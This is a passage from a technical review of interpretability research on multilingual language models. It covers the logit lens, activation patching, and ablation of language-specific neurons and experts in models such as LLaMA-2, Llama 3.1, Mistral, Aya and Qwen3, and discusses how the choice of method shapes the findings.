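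Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to LLaMA-2. Their prompts listed four French words with Chinese translations, then gave a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read off the probabilities of 花 and "flower" after each layer. This is what they saw in the largest model, which has 80 layers:

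| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Nearly equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens |
| 41–70 | A few likely tokens, with the English word ahead of the Chinese one |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word ahead |

English appeared in the middle layers even though the prompt contained only French and Chinese. It also came first when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English.

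### Is the shared middle English?

Zhao and colleagues believe that models solve problems in English in the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues instead prefer the interpretation that these layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

To see how this could happen, suppose the stream has only two numbers, the first representing the concept of a flower and the second a push towards Chinese. The unembedding matrix represents "flower" as (1, 0) and 花 as (0.6, 0.8). A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the stream.

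| Stream | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | More likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers: (5, 0) | 5 | 3 | "flower", 88% |
| After the late layers add (0, 5): (5, 5) | 5 | 7 | 花, 88% |

The residual stream in the middle layers contains no information about language. The logit lens shows English there because the English word lies closer to the concept, not because the model has translated anything into English. Wendler and colleagues attribute this closeness to the large amount of English in the training text. If an ablation removed the late layers' push toward the target language, the model would write "flower".

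Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of the residual stream affects the token scores. The share stays at around 20% until layer 70, then rises to 30% as Chinese becomes dominant. The middle layers therefore hold a lot of information that the logit lens can't show, possibly including which language to write.

The lens may also exaggerate the role of English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with two other methods on the same models. The first was the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction before the unembedding matrix. The second matched each residual stream against those the model produces on text in each language. Both methods assigned less probability to English, and more to the language of the task, than the ordinary lens did. The second method differed most from the ordinary lens in models such as Llama 3.1, between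 halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers.

The tuned lens is also biased. It is trained to predict the model's final output, which could hide an intermediate step in English, so Wendler and colleagues avoided it. Bayazit and colleagues accept that they can't tell which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

The answer also depends on the model. Bayazit and colleagues found that English competed less strongly in Aya-23 than in LLaMA-2, and less still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, uses the logit lens to show that Qwen-3 shifts to English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking do.

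The middle layers still carry information about the input language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the residual stream over each sentence and compared the result with the average for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to their own language's average.

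Martins and Dunn take this as evidence against a strict division between language-specific and language-neutral layers. It doesn't rule out a shared representation of meaning, because a stream of several thousand numbers can hold both that and language-specific information. The model must also keep some record of the input language for the late layers to answer in it. "Shared" is therefore a better word than "neutral" for the middle layers, and in models such as LLaMA-2 the shared part leans towards English.

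### Copying the middle of one run into another

All of these methods read the residual stream without changing it. Qian and Scherrer changed it to test what it does. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the stream at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a run on a different sentence. If both copies have the same effect, that effect can't depend on the sentence's content.

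In Gemma-3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying a stream made little difference before layer 15. At layer 16, a stream from a translation into English tended to turn the output into English, whether or not it came from the same sentence. A stream from the same sentence began to work better than one from a different sentence only at layer 17.

Qian and Scherrer got the same result with reading-comprehension questions that the model got right in one language but wrong in another. Copying the stream from the correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a stream from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

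For languages other than English, copying mostly took effect later, around layers 22 to 24, and changed the output language less often. It did so in at most 12% of cases when the two translations were into Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and in at most 8% when they were into Ukrainian and Russian.

Qian and Scherrer describe the signal at layer 16 as a default to English. But the copied streams came from prompts that asked for English, so the result may only show that English is the easiest language to impose. The low figures for closely related languages are also hard to interpret, because the experiment changed only one token in one layer, and the information that separates Swedish from Norwegian may sit at other tokens or in several layers at once.

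### Where the language-specific neurons lie

Tang, Kojima, Zhao and their colleagues found language-specific neurons in both the early and late layers of older models such as LLaMA-2. That fits the three-stage account, with one group of neurons for reading a language and another for writing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, Gurgurov and colleagues found most LAPE neurons in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28 and only small peaks before layer 10. Mistral-Nemo and Aya Expanse also have most of theirs in the later layers.

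Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data explain the change. The selection method probably matters too. In Aya Expanse 8B, LAPE finds mainly late neurons. Tezuka and Inoue instead measured how much of the variation in each neuron's activation is explained by the language of the text, and they found language-specific neurons in both the first and last few layers of the same model. The methods also give different results on BLOOM, where Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons mainly in late layers and Zeng and colleagues found them at both ends of the model. If LAPE finds few early neurons, that is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no early neurons tied to one language.

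For Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence on the late layers comes from several methods and agrees fairly well:

| Layers (of 32) | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Copying the stream can turn the output into English | Qian and Scherrer |
| 14 | Copying the stream starts to transfer content | Qian and Scherrer |
| 17–28 | Most LAPE neurons | Gurgurov and colleagues |
| 24 | Specific languages other than English start to take effect | Qian and Scherrer |
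| 25–30 | Most target-language tokens appear under the logit lens | Gurgurov and colleagues |

Most LAPE neurons in this model come after the point where content becomes available, and many are close to where the output language becomes visible. They could therefore influence which language the model writes, but their position alone doesn't show that they do. Neurons near the output would respond differently to different languages even if they only helped to spell words.

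### Neurons that move text between languages and the shared space

Tezuka and Inoue looked for neurons by their effect on the residual stream. They propose two types of these "transfer neurons". Type-1 neurons, which they looked for in layers 1 to 20, move the stream from a language's own region into the shared space. Type-2 neurons, which they looked for in layers 21 to 32, move it from the shared space into a language's region.

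Tezuka and Inoue take 1,000 sentences in each language and, at every layer, average the residual streams at the sentences' last tokens. This average, or centroid, marks the middle of that language's region. For the shared space, they average the residual streams of English sentences together with those of their translations, assuming that the shared space is close to English.

They then score each neuron by how far it moves the stream towards a centroid:

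score = similarity(stream + aⱼvⱼ, centroid) − similarity(stream, centroid)

Here, aⱼvⱼ is the neuron's contribution, and the stream is taken just before the feed-forward block. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the Japanese centroid points along (0, 1), the stream is (4, 3) and a neuron adds (−1, 1). The stream becomes (3, 4), and its similarity to the centroid rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the neuron scores 0.2 on this sentence. Its final score is the average over all sentences.

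For each of four languages (Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian), Tezuka and Inoue selected the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type, about 0.2% of the model's neurons. Most of the late neurons are in the last layer.

Only the late neurons are clearly language-specific. In Llama-3-8B, the language of the text explains an average of 16–25% of the variation in their activations. For the early neurons, the figure is 16% in Japanese but only 3–5% in the other three languages. The early sets for Dutch and Italian also overlap heavily, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.75. This overlap would make sense if the early neurons have to map every language into the same shared space, but it means that ablating the "Italian" early neurons also removes most of the Dutch ones.

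The late neurons are more selective. Tezuka and Inoue compared the average residual stream for Japanese text in Llama-3-8B's last layer with and without ablation. The similarity was 0.39 when they zeroed the Japanese late neurons but 0.78 when they zeroed the Dutch ones.

### What early damage does

To test understanding, Tezuka and Inoue asked short factual questions. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one (F1), and looked at questions on which the unmodified model scored above 0.5. The table shows how much the average score changed when they zeroed the early transfer neurons for the question's language, and when they instead zeroed 1,000 random neurons from the same layers.

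| Model | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 | −0.01 to −0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.21 | 0 to −0.02 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.28 | 0 to −0.02 |

In Llama-3-8B, Italian fell from 0.64 to 0.15, whereas random ablation cost it 0.04. The early neurons clearly matter for answering questions.

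The three-stage account does not easily explain the differences between languages. Under this account, Japanese and Korean should depend most on the neurons that bring them into the shared space, because they start furthest from English. Yet they lost less than Dutch and Italian in every model. Tezuka and Inoue's measurements of the residual stream fit the account better. With the early neurons off, Dutch and Italian sentences were still more similar to their English translations than to unrelated English sentences, while in Japanese and Korean this difference almost disappeared.

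On MMLU-ProX, a harder multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-8B with its early neurons off scored exactly zero in Japanese, Korean and French, on every subject from law to physics. The questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would get about 10% right. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. Mistral also fell below 10% in Japanese and Korean, while Aya stayed well above it in all three languages.

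The free-text experiment supports this suspicion. Tezuka and Inoue asked the models to write open-ended texts, such as emails, and examined 50 per language under each condition. Without the early neurons, Llama-3-8B wrote gibberish in all four languages. Mistral became less fluent, looping in Italian and writing short fragments in Dutch, but its Japanese and Korean remained mostly intact. Aya stayed generally coherent.

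These differences match how far the ablation moved the residual stream. At layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the average stream after ablation had almost no similarity to the normal one, with values between −0.15 and 0.06. In Mistral the similarity was at least 0.83, and in Aya at least 0.89. Ablating the same number of neurons evidently has a far larger effect in Llama-3-8B, perhaps because some of them are needed to process any text.

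Tezuka and Inoue report no test with English questions, which would have been a good check. If the early neurons only bring other languages into an English-like space, the model should still answer English questions in English when those neurons are switched off. If its English output collapses too, the neurons do something more basic.

### What late damage does

Without the late neurons, the models sometimes answered sensibly in another language. Tezuka and Inoue print these examples:

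| Model | Request | Reply with the late neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | In Japanese: apologise to a manager for a missed deadline | An English email beginning "Dear Mr. Smith" |
| Mistral 7B | In Italian: complain to a seller about damaged goods | An English email asking for a replacement or refund |
| Aya Expanse 8B | In Japanese: explain the causes of climate change | A Chinese answer about fossil fuels and deforestation |
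| Aya Expanse 8B | In Korean: explain the causes of overpopulation | Korean sentences with many words in Chinese characters |

In the first three cases, the model had evidently interpreted the request correctly. Mistral even followed it better after ablation. It wrote the customer's complaint, whereas the unmodified model had answered in Italian as if it were the seller's support team, thanking the customer for getting in touch.

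The three-stage account predicts this, but it wasn't the usual result. Llama-3-8B often produced gibberish, much as it did without the early neurons. Mistral switched language only occasionally. More often, its Italian looped and its Dutch stopped too soon, as they did when the early neurons were ablated. Aya rarely wrote badly broken sentences but repeated itself a lot, and only some of its answers changed language or mixed two languages.

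Tezuka and Inoue didn't count how often each outcome occurred. They judged the texts themselves, using machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian, which they don't speak well. They report that models tend to switch to a close language, but Llama-3-8B's switch from Japanese to English is an exception.

The results therefore only partly support the prediction. Tezuka and Inoue mention coherent answers in another language only after late ablation, which is a real difference between the two types. But early ablation often damaged the writing as well as the understanding, and late ablation often damaged the writing without changing the language. They tested question answering only with the early neurons switched off, so they did not measure how much the models still understood without the late ones. Such a test would have to accept correct answers in any language, since "Tokyo" in English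 would otherwise count as a wrong answer to a Japanese question.

### Lost choice or broken words?

The late neurons may have nothing to do with choosing a language. Most of them are in the last layer, just before the model picks a token, so no later layer can repair any damage. Zeroing 1,000 neurons there might just disrupt the production of words. Llama-3-8B's gibberish fits this explanation, and the writing experiment didn't zero random neurons as a control.

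If the model can still write a fluent English email, though, the damage must fall mainly on Japanese or Italian, so general disruption can't explain the result. The Japanese neurons' selective effect on the residual stream also suggests that they do something specific to Japanese.

A narrower, more plausible form of the objection is that each late neuron may raise the scores of certain Japanese words, without any neuron or group of neurons representing a decision to write in Japanese. Removing enough of these neurons would then let English words outscore Japanese ones token by token, and the result would look like a change of language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) partly supports this view. It finds many language-specific neurons throughout a model and suggests that they have narrow functions, such as producing one part of speech in one language. It finds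 no neuron that controls the output language by itself.

Aya's answer about overpopulation also fits the word-by-word explanation. Tezuka and Inoue describe it as a mixture of Korean and Japanese. But many Korean nouns can be written in Chinese characters, and the particles attached to those nouns in Aya's answer are still Korean. The word for "excess" first appears as 過剩, the form used in Korean and traditional Chinese, and later as 過剰, which has the Japanese form of the second character. The grammar stayed Korean while individual words changed script, which would be surprising if the ablation had removed a single decision about which language to write.

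Language-specific neurons in the last layers don't always have much influence. When Zhao and colleagues switched them off in Mistral, its summaries hardly changed. Tezuka and Inoue also saw Mistral change language only occasionally, so the two results may not differ much. If Tezuka and Inoue's effect was stronger, it could be because they selected neurons that push the residual stream towards a particular language.

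## How do the effects differ between models and between pairs of languages?

Without its French neurons, BLOOM switched to Spanish after every prompt, whereas Mistral rarely switched out of Italian or Dutch without its late neurons for those languages. These differences could come from the models, the languages or the way researchers chose the neurons. The effect of language is the easiest to isolate, because in several experiments researchers used one method to switch off the neurons for many languages in the same model.

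### When ablating one language harms another

Switching off one language's neurons often harms a second language as well. The simplest reason for this collateral damage is that the two languages share neurons. These are the best-documented overlaps among LAPE neurons:

| Model | Languages | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | Chinese and Japanese | About 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swedish and Danish | 290 neurons: 69% of the Swedish set, 67% of the Danish |
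| Llama 3.1 8B | Dutch and Afrikaans | 250 neurons: 69% of the Dutch set, 55% of the Afrikaans |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese, Tibetan or Hindi with Latin-script languages | Very little |

The Llama 3.1 percentages follow from the neuron counts that Gurgurov and colleagues list. Their text puts the Swedish and Danish shares at about three-quarters, which doesn't match those counts. Switching off the Afrikaans neurons also switches off 69% of the Dutch ones, while the reverse switches off only 55% of the Afrikaans ones, so the damage need not be equal in both directions. Gurgurov and colleagues report these overlaps but not how much damage they cause to Dutch or Swedish.

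It is also unclear whether languages share neurons because they are related or because they have similar scripts. Swedish and Danish are closely related and have nearly the same alphabet, while Chinese and Tibetan differ from the Latin-script languages in both ancestry and script. Polish and Russian are related but use different scripts, so their overlap would better distinguish the two explanations.

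Small models trained on only two languages provide some evidence that relatedness between languages matters. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on one of 15 first languages and then added English. The overlap between neurons involved in grammar depended on how close the first language was to English in syntax. This link was stronger when the model trained longer on its first language before English was added. However, these neurons are not language-specific, and the neurons that LAPE selects respond much more to script than to word order.

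The effects also depend on how many neurons are switched off. As Tang and colleagues enlarged the set of French neurons, switching it off began to harm Spanish but hardly any other language. LAPE selects the most language-specific neurons first, so a larger set includes less specific ones. French and Spanish are the closest pair among the seven languages in that experiment, so it makes sense that Spanish suffered first.

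The counts for Llama 3.1 support this explanation, though the change is small. If LAPE's percentages refer to all of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, the selected neurons belong to an average of 2.2 languages when LAPE keeps the top 1% and 2.4 when it keeps the top 5%.

The measure also affects which two languages appear to be harmed most by switching off each other's neurons. In LLaMA-2's perplexity, the harm is greatest between Chinese and Japanese, but in GPT-4's scores for whole answers, French and Spanish harm each other more than Chinese and Japanese do.

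### Collateral damage between unrelated languages

Disabling the parts of a model tied to one language can also harm an unrelated language, as an experiment on a mixture-of-experts model shows. Each layer of such a model has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of this type from Alibaba. They stopped the router from choosing the experts tied to one language. This differs from zero ablation because it removes whole networks rather than single neurons, and the router replaces them with the next-best experts.

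Blocking the Bengali experts in the first five layers cut accuracy on Swahili maths problems from 54.8% to 34.4%. Blocking the early experts of any other language except Swahili itself left Swahili accuracy between 47.6% and 52.4%. Blocking the Swahili experts cut Bengali accuracy from 84.8% to 72.8%, while blocking other languages' experts barely affected it.

Bengali and Swahili are unrelated and use different scripts, but both made up a relatively small part of the model's training data. An expert counts as "exclusive" to a language if that language accounts for more than 40% of the sum of the expert's rates of use across all ten languages, so other languages can still use it. For example, an expert could count as exclusive to Bengali even if Swahili accounted for another 35%.

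If an ablation hits parts of the model that every language needs, performance collapses in all of them. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed the 1% of weights in Qwen2.5-7B that mattered most across English, Chinese and French. Perplexity on an English test text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language caused more selective damage and left the model working overall. A selection method that doesn't filter out shared parts can therefore make any two languages look closely linked.

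### English and the low-resource languages

English has by far the fewest LAPE neurons in every model that Gurgurov and colleagues examined. At the 1% setting, they found 61 in Llama 3.1, 32 in Mistral-Nemo, and 55 and 51 in the two sizes of Aya Expanse, a model family built for 23 languages. The low count is therefore not limited to models trained almost entirely on English.

Zero ablation barely harms English, even when the selection method finds more English neurons than LAPE does. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* finds 188 in Llama 3.1 8B, with an average activation of 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages. This is what one would expect if English were the model's default. Setting these neurons to zero barely changes their activation on English text and raises perplexity by only 1%, so it can't test whether low activation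 in them matters for processing English. Setting them to their average on other languages multiplies English perplexity by 4.3.

English was also unusually robust in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Blocking the English experts in the last five layers still left 98.8% of maths answers in English. The router may have sent tokens to other experts that produce English equally well.

The effects of ablation are hard to judge in low-resource languages, those with little training text, because the unmodified model often handles them badly. On a four-option reading test, Llama 3.1 scores 84.7% in English but only 31.6% in Tibetan. Guessing would give 25%, so an ablation that completely destroyed the model's Tibetan would lower its score by only about seven points. Similarly, if a model often answers Indonesian questions in English, an ablation has less Indonesian output to remove.

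Perplexity doesn't have this limit, and it sometimes shows very large damage in languages with little support. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, officially supports French and Spanish but not Vietnamese or Indonesian. Zeroing the LAPE neurons raised its perplexity by 7% in French and 9% in Spanish, but by 90% in Indonesian and 573% in Vietnamese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* suggests that a model may depend on a few neurons for languages it barely supports. The size of the neuron set doesn't explain the difference between Vietnamese and French, since the sets have 547 and 539 neurons.

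For such languages, loss of ability and change of language are also difficult to separate. Blocking the late Swahili experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut accuracy on Swahili maths problems from 54.8% to 20.4%, but the share of answers in Swahili fell only from 90.8% to 85.6%. Blocking the late French experts cut the share of answers in French from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%.

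### What different models write

The table compares the main findings on output. The second column describes the training text only in general terms if the model's developers have not published a breakdown by language.

| Model | Training text | What researchers switched off | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 90% English | Chinese neurons, set to zero (Tang and colleagues) | Traditional Chinese mixed with English |
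| BLOOM 7B | 34% English, 18% Chinese, 14% French | French neurons (Zeng and colleagues) | Spanish |
| Llama-3-8B | About 5% non-English | Late transfer neurons for four languages (Tezuka and Inoue) | Often gibberish, sometimes another language |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 5% non-English | English neurons, set to −1 (Gurgurov and colleagues) | Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases |
| Mistral 7B | Undisclosed | Late transfer neurons for four languages (Tezuka and Inoue) | Loops and fragments, occasionally another language |
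| Mistral-Nemo 12B | Multilingual | English neurons, set to −2.5 (Gurgurov and colleagues) | Much like Llama 3.1, with a slightly different order of languages |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Multilingual | Late transfer neurons for four languages (Tezuka and Inoue) | Mostly coherent but repetitive, sometimes another language |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mostly English | Hindi neurons that survive shuffling, set to zero (Verma and colleagues) | Latin letters within Hindi words |
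| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mostly English and Chinese | French experts in the last five layers (Chen and colleagues) | 4% of maths answers in French, down from 88% |

Most rows differ in language, selection method and prompts as well as in model. For example, LLaMA-2 was tested with an open question in Chinese and BLOOM with Bible verses in French, so the contrast between them can't show that a more balanced training mix makes a model fall back on a related language.

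The three rows from Tezuka and Inoue are the fairest comparison, because they ablated 1,000 neurons in each model, chose them in the same way and used the same four languages. Llama-3-8B broke down far more often than Aya Expanse 8B. This difference has at least two possible causes, because Aya had more multilingual training and had also been trained to follow instructions.

### The same method in different models

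*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares models more strictly, but it measures perplexity rather than output. It applies LAPE to three models with the same seven languages, selects 1% of the neurons in each model and sets each language's neurons to zero. The table shows the factor by which ablation raised perplexity in the target language.

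| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chinese | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Spanish | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Indonesian | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Vietnamese | 1.5 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 2.7 | 24.2 |

Switching off language-specific neurons harms Qwen3 4B's output far more than Llama 3.1's in every language except English and Chinese, which dominate Qwen's training text. Qwen's French set is smaller than Llama's (667 neurons compared with 822), but its language-specific neurons have larger activations. The French ones average 2.88 on French text, compared with 0.65 in Llama, so setting them to zero is a bigger change relative to other languages. Activation size can't be the full explanation, because Qwen's Japanese neurons have smaller activations than its French ones, yet switching them off has a larger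 effect.

The low figures for Chinese are partly due to how neurons are assigned to languages. In this version of LAPE, the counts for the seven languages add up to the number of neurons selected, so each neuron belongs to only one language. Many of the neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese may be counted as Japanese. Tang and colleagues let a neuron belong to both, which would make the Chinese ablation look more harmful.

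### Different methods in the same model

The method used to select neurons can change which of two models looks more fragile. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also tested Aya-23 8B, an earlier multilingual model in the Aya family, this time with mean replacement. With LAPE neurons, perplexity in the target language rose by an average factor of 1.8 in Llama 3.1 and 1.3 in Aya-23, which suggests that the more multilingual model is harder to damage. With neurons chosen by their full range of activations, Aya-23 looked more fragile, with a factor of 4.8 compared with 3.3 for Llama 3.1.

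In LLaMA-2 7B, masking LAPE neurons hardly changes reading-comprehension scores. When *CRANE* masked the same number of neurons chosen by relevance, accuracy in Vietnamese fell from 37.2% to 22.3%, about the level of guessing. This gap comes from how the neurons were chosen, but it could easily have been mistaken for a difference between models if two papers had each used one of the methods on a different model.

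The effect also depends on the task, even with the same model and ablation. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems and on translations in which the prompt named the output language. The figures are the percentages of answers in the right language before and after they blocked that language's late experts.

| Language | Maths problems | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| French | 88.0 → 3.6 | 90.8 → 13.1 |
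| German | 86.0 → 12.4 | 95.7 → 21.3 |
| Bengali | 97.6 → 24.8 | 99.6 → 46.4 |
| Japanese | 74.8 → 50.8 | 99.6 → 73.7 |
| Swahili | 90.8 → 85.6 | 99.1 → 82.1 |
| Chinese | 95.2 → 89.2 | 99.4 → 65.7 |
| Spanish | 95.6 → 90.4 | 93.6 → 85.6 |

Chinese lost 6 points on maths but 34 on translation. Blocking the German experts cut the share of maths answers in Chinese from 95.2% to 68.4% but had no effect on translation into Chinese. Chen and colleagues don't explain this result, and there is no obvious linguistic reason for it.

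The contrast between French and Spanish holds in both tasks. It is surprising because the languages are closely related and both have plenty of training text, and it shows that relatedness and data volume don't determine how easily ablation suppresses a language. The 40% threshold may have assigned far fewer experts to Spanish than to French, which would have made the Spanish ablation weaker.

Mixture-of-experts models may also differ from one another. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the use of experts in Hebrew and English in two base models with 128 experts per layer. It classified 44% of the experts as shared by the two languages in a Qwen model and 73% in an Nvidia Nemotron model. However, it averaged scores across all layers for experts with the same number, even though these are separate networks. The averages may therefore hide much of the specialization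 within individual layers.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Tang and colleagues report that neurons in larger LLaMA-2 models tend to specialize in one language instead of serving two or more. Their neuron counts don't clearly support this. Dividing the total for the seven languages by the number of neurons selected gives the average number of languages per neuron:

| LLaMA-2 model | Neurons selected | Total over the seven languages | Languages per neuron |
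|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | About 3,520 | 5,024 | 1.43 |
| 13B | About 5,530 | 8,238 | 1.49 |
| 70B | About 22,900 | 34,527 | 1.51 |

The average number of languages per neuron rises slightly with model size, whereas more specialization should normally lower it. Single-language neurons could still be more common in the largest model if a few of its other neurons served many languages, but the totals aren't detailed enough to tell.

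Model size seems to matter for English. The English share of LLaMA-2's selected neurons grows from 2.7% in the 7B model to 3.7% in the 70B model. In Llama 3.1, mean replacement of the English LAPE neurons raises English perplexity by less than 1% in the 8B model but by 26% in the 70B model. When neurons are chosen by their full range of activations instead, the damage to English is almost the same at both sizes. The 70B model may therefore depend on its English neurons no more than the 8B model does, and LAPE may just be better at finding them in the larger model.

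None of these comparisons measures how often the output changes language in a small and a large version of the same model. The evidence on instruction tuning has a similar gap. LAPE ablation causes language-specific damage in both base models such as Llama 3.1 and instruction-tuned models such as Aya-23, but Aya-23 has no public base version to compare it with. An instruction-tuned model may have learned to answer in the user's language, which could make it more resistant to ablation. Testing this would require running the same prompts on a base model and its instruction-tuned version, with the same neurons ablated in both, and counting the languages of the replies.

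## Do the ablated neurons really control the output language?

A neuron can be active mainly on French without the model needing it to write French. Its fixed vector may be too short to matter, other neurons may add the same thing to the residual stream, or later layers may not use it. Le and Li raise this objection to LAPE in *CRANE* and argue that a neuron should count as language-specific only if switching it off harms that language more than others.

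Armstrong and colleagues found a case where the objection clearly applies. They gave three models exam questions from four subject areas, including biomedicine and the humanities. A simple classifier could identify the area from the models' activations with over 85% accuracy, but zeroing the neurons most skewed towards one area harmed performance in that area at most 2.4 times as much as in the others, on average. When they used languages and computer code instead of subjects, the ratio was at least 37. Zeroing language-specific neurons therefore had a much more selective effect than zeroing subject neurons, but the language experiment measured how well the models predict text, not which language they write.

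### Necessity and sufficiency

French neurons are necessary for French output if the model stops writing French when they are switched off. They are sufficient if setting them to their usual French values makes the model write French when it would otherwise have used another language.

Both tests need a comparison with other neurons, because ablating enough neurons of any kind will stop a model from writing French. The output also has to be readable. A correct answer in Spanish after the French neurons are ablated is much better evidence that those neurons affect the choice of language than gibberish is.

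In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two tests can disagree. Suppose a model has two groups of French neurons, A and B:

| How the groups work | Switch off A only | Activate A only |
|---|---|---|
| French needs both groups | French stops | No French |
| Either group is enough | French continues | French starts |

In the second case, an experimenter who ablates one group at a time will wrongly conclude that neither group matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns about this kind of redundancy and recommends checking that ablating the components destroys the behaviour, that restoring them brings it back, and that the effect carries over to new examples.

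Saha and colleagues call a component necessary if their method of steering a model towards Hindi works much worse without it. That test shows which components, including neurons, the steering method depends on, but not whether the unmodified model needs them to write Hindi.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

CRANE selects neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output's score among the neurons that produced it, working backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron's share is called its relevance, and the relevances in each layer must add up to the output score, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. For example, if a word has a score of 6, three neurons might have relevances of 4, 3 and −1. A neuron that is very active but has no effect on the word gets a relevance near zero. PLND could still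 select that neuron, because PLND measures the change in the layer's output whether or not the change affects the next word.

CRANE doesn't simply keep the neurons with the highest relevance. It collects each neuron's relevance on many texts in a language and computes the kurtosis of these values:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

R is a neuron's relevance on one text, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme values. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on one French text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. If its relevance is 10 on half the texts and 0 on the rest, the kurtosis is 1. CRANE looks for neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

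Le and Li use kurtosis only to choose candidate neurons, then test whether the model depends on them by setting them to zero. Kurtosis is an odd way to look for necessary neurons, since a neuron that contributes steadily to every French sentence could have low kurtosis. A neuron whose relevance is always tiny could also have high kurtosis, because dividing by σ⁴ removes the scale.

### What happened without the CRANE neurons

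Le and Li devised a score called LangSpec-F1 to measure the result. It is calculated from the loss in the target language (L), the largest loss in any other language (M), and the target language's score before the ablation (S). Improvements count as a loss of zero.

precision = L / (L + M)

recall = L / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the percentage of questions that LLaMA-2 7B answered correctly on a multiple-choice test in each language. The Vietnamese test is Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, and the others are general-knowledge exams. Each random set has as many neurons as the set for the language named.

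| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
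| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

The Vietnamese CRANE neurons had the strongest effect. Without them, Vietnamese accuracy fell by 14.9 points, to about the level of guessing. But English accuracy also fell by 10.6 points, about half of its margin above guessing. The precision is 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, and the recall is 14.9 / 37.2, or 0.40.

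LAPE scored lower than random selection on LangSpec-F1, mainly because switching off its neurons did almost no damage. The Chinese LAPE neurons have a precision of 1, since neither of the other languages got worse, but a recall of only 0.02. Random sets aren't aimed at any language, but they do more damage, probably because they include neurons that the model uses in every language, which LAPE tends to exclude. LangSpec-F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the random controls.

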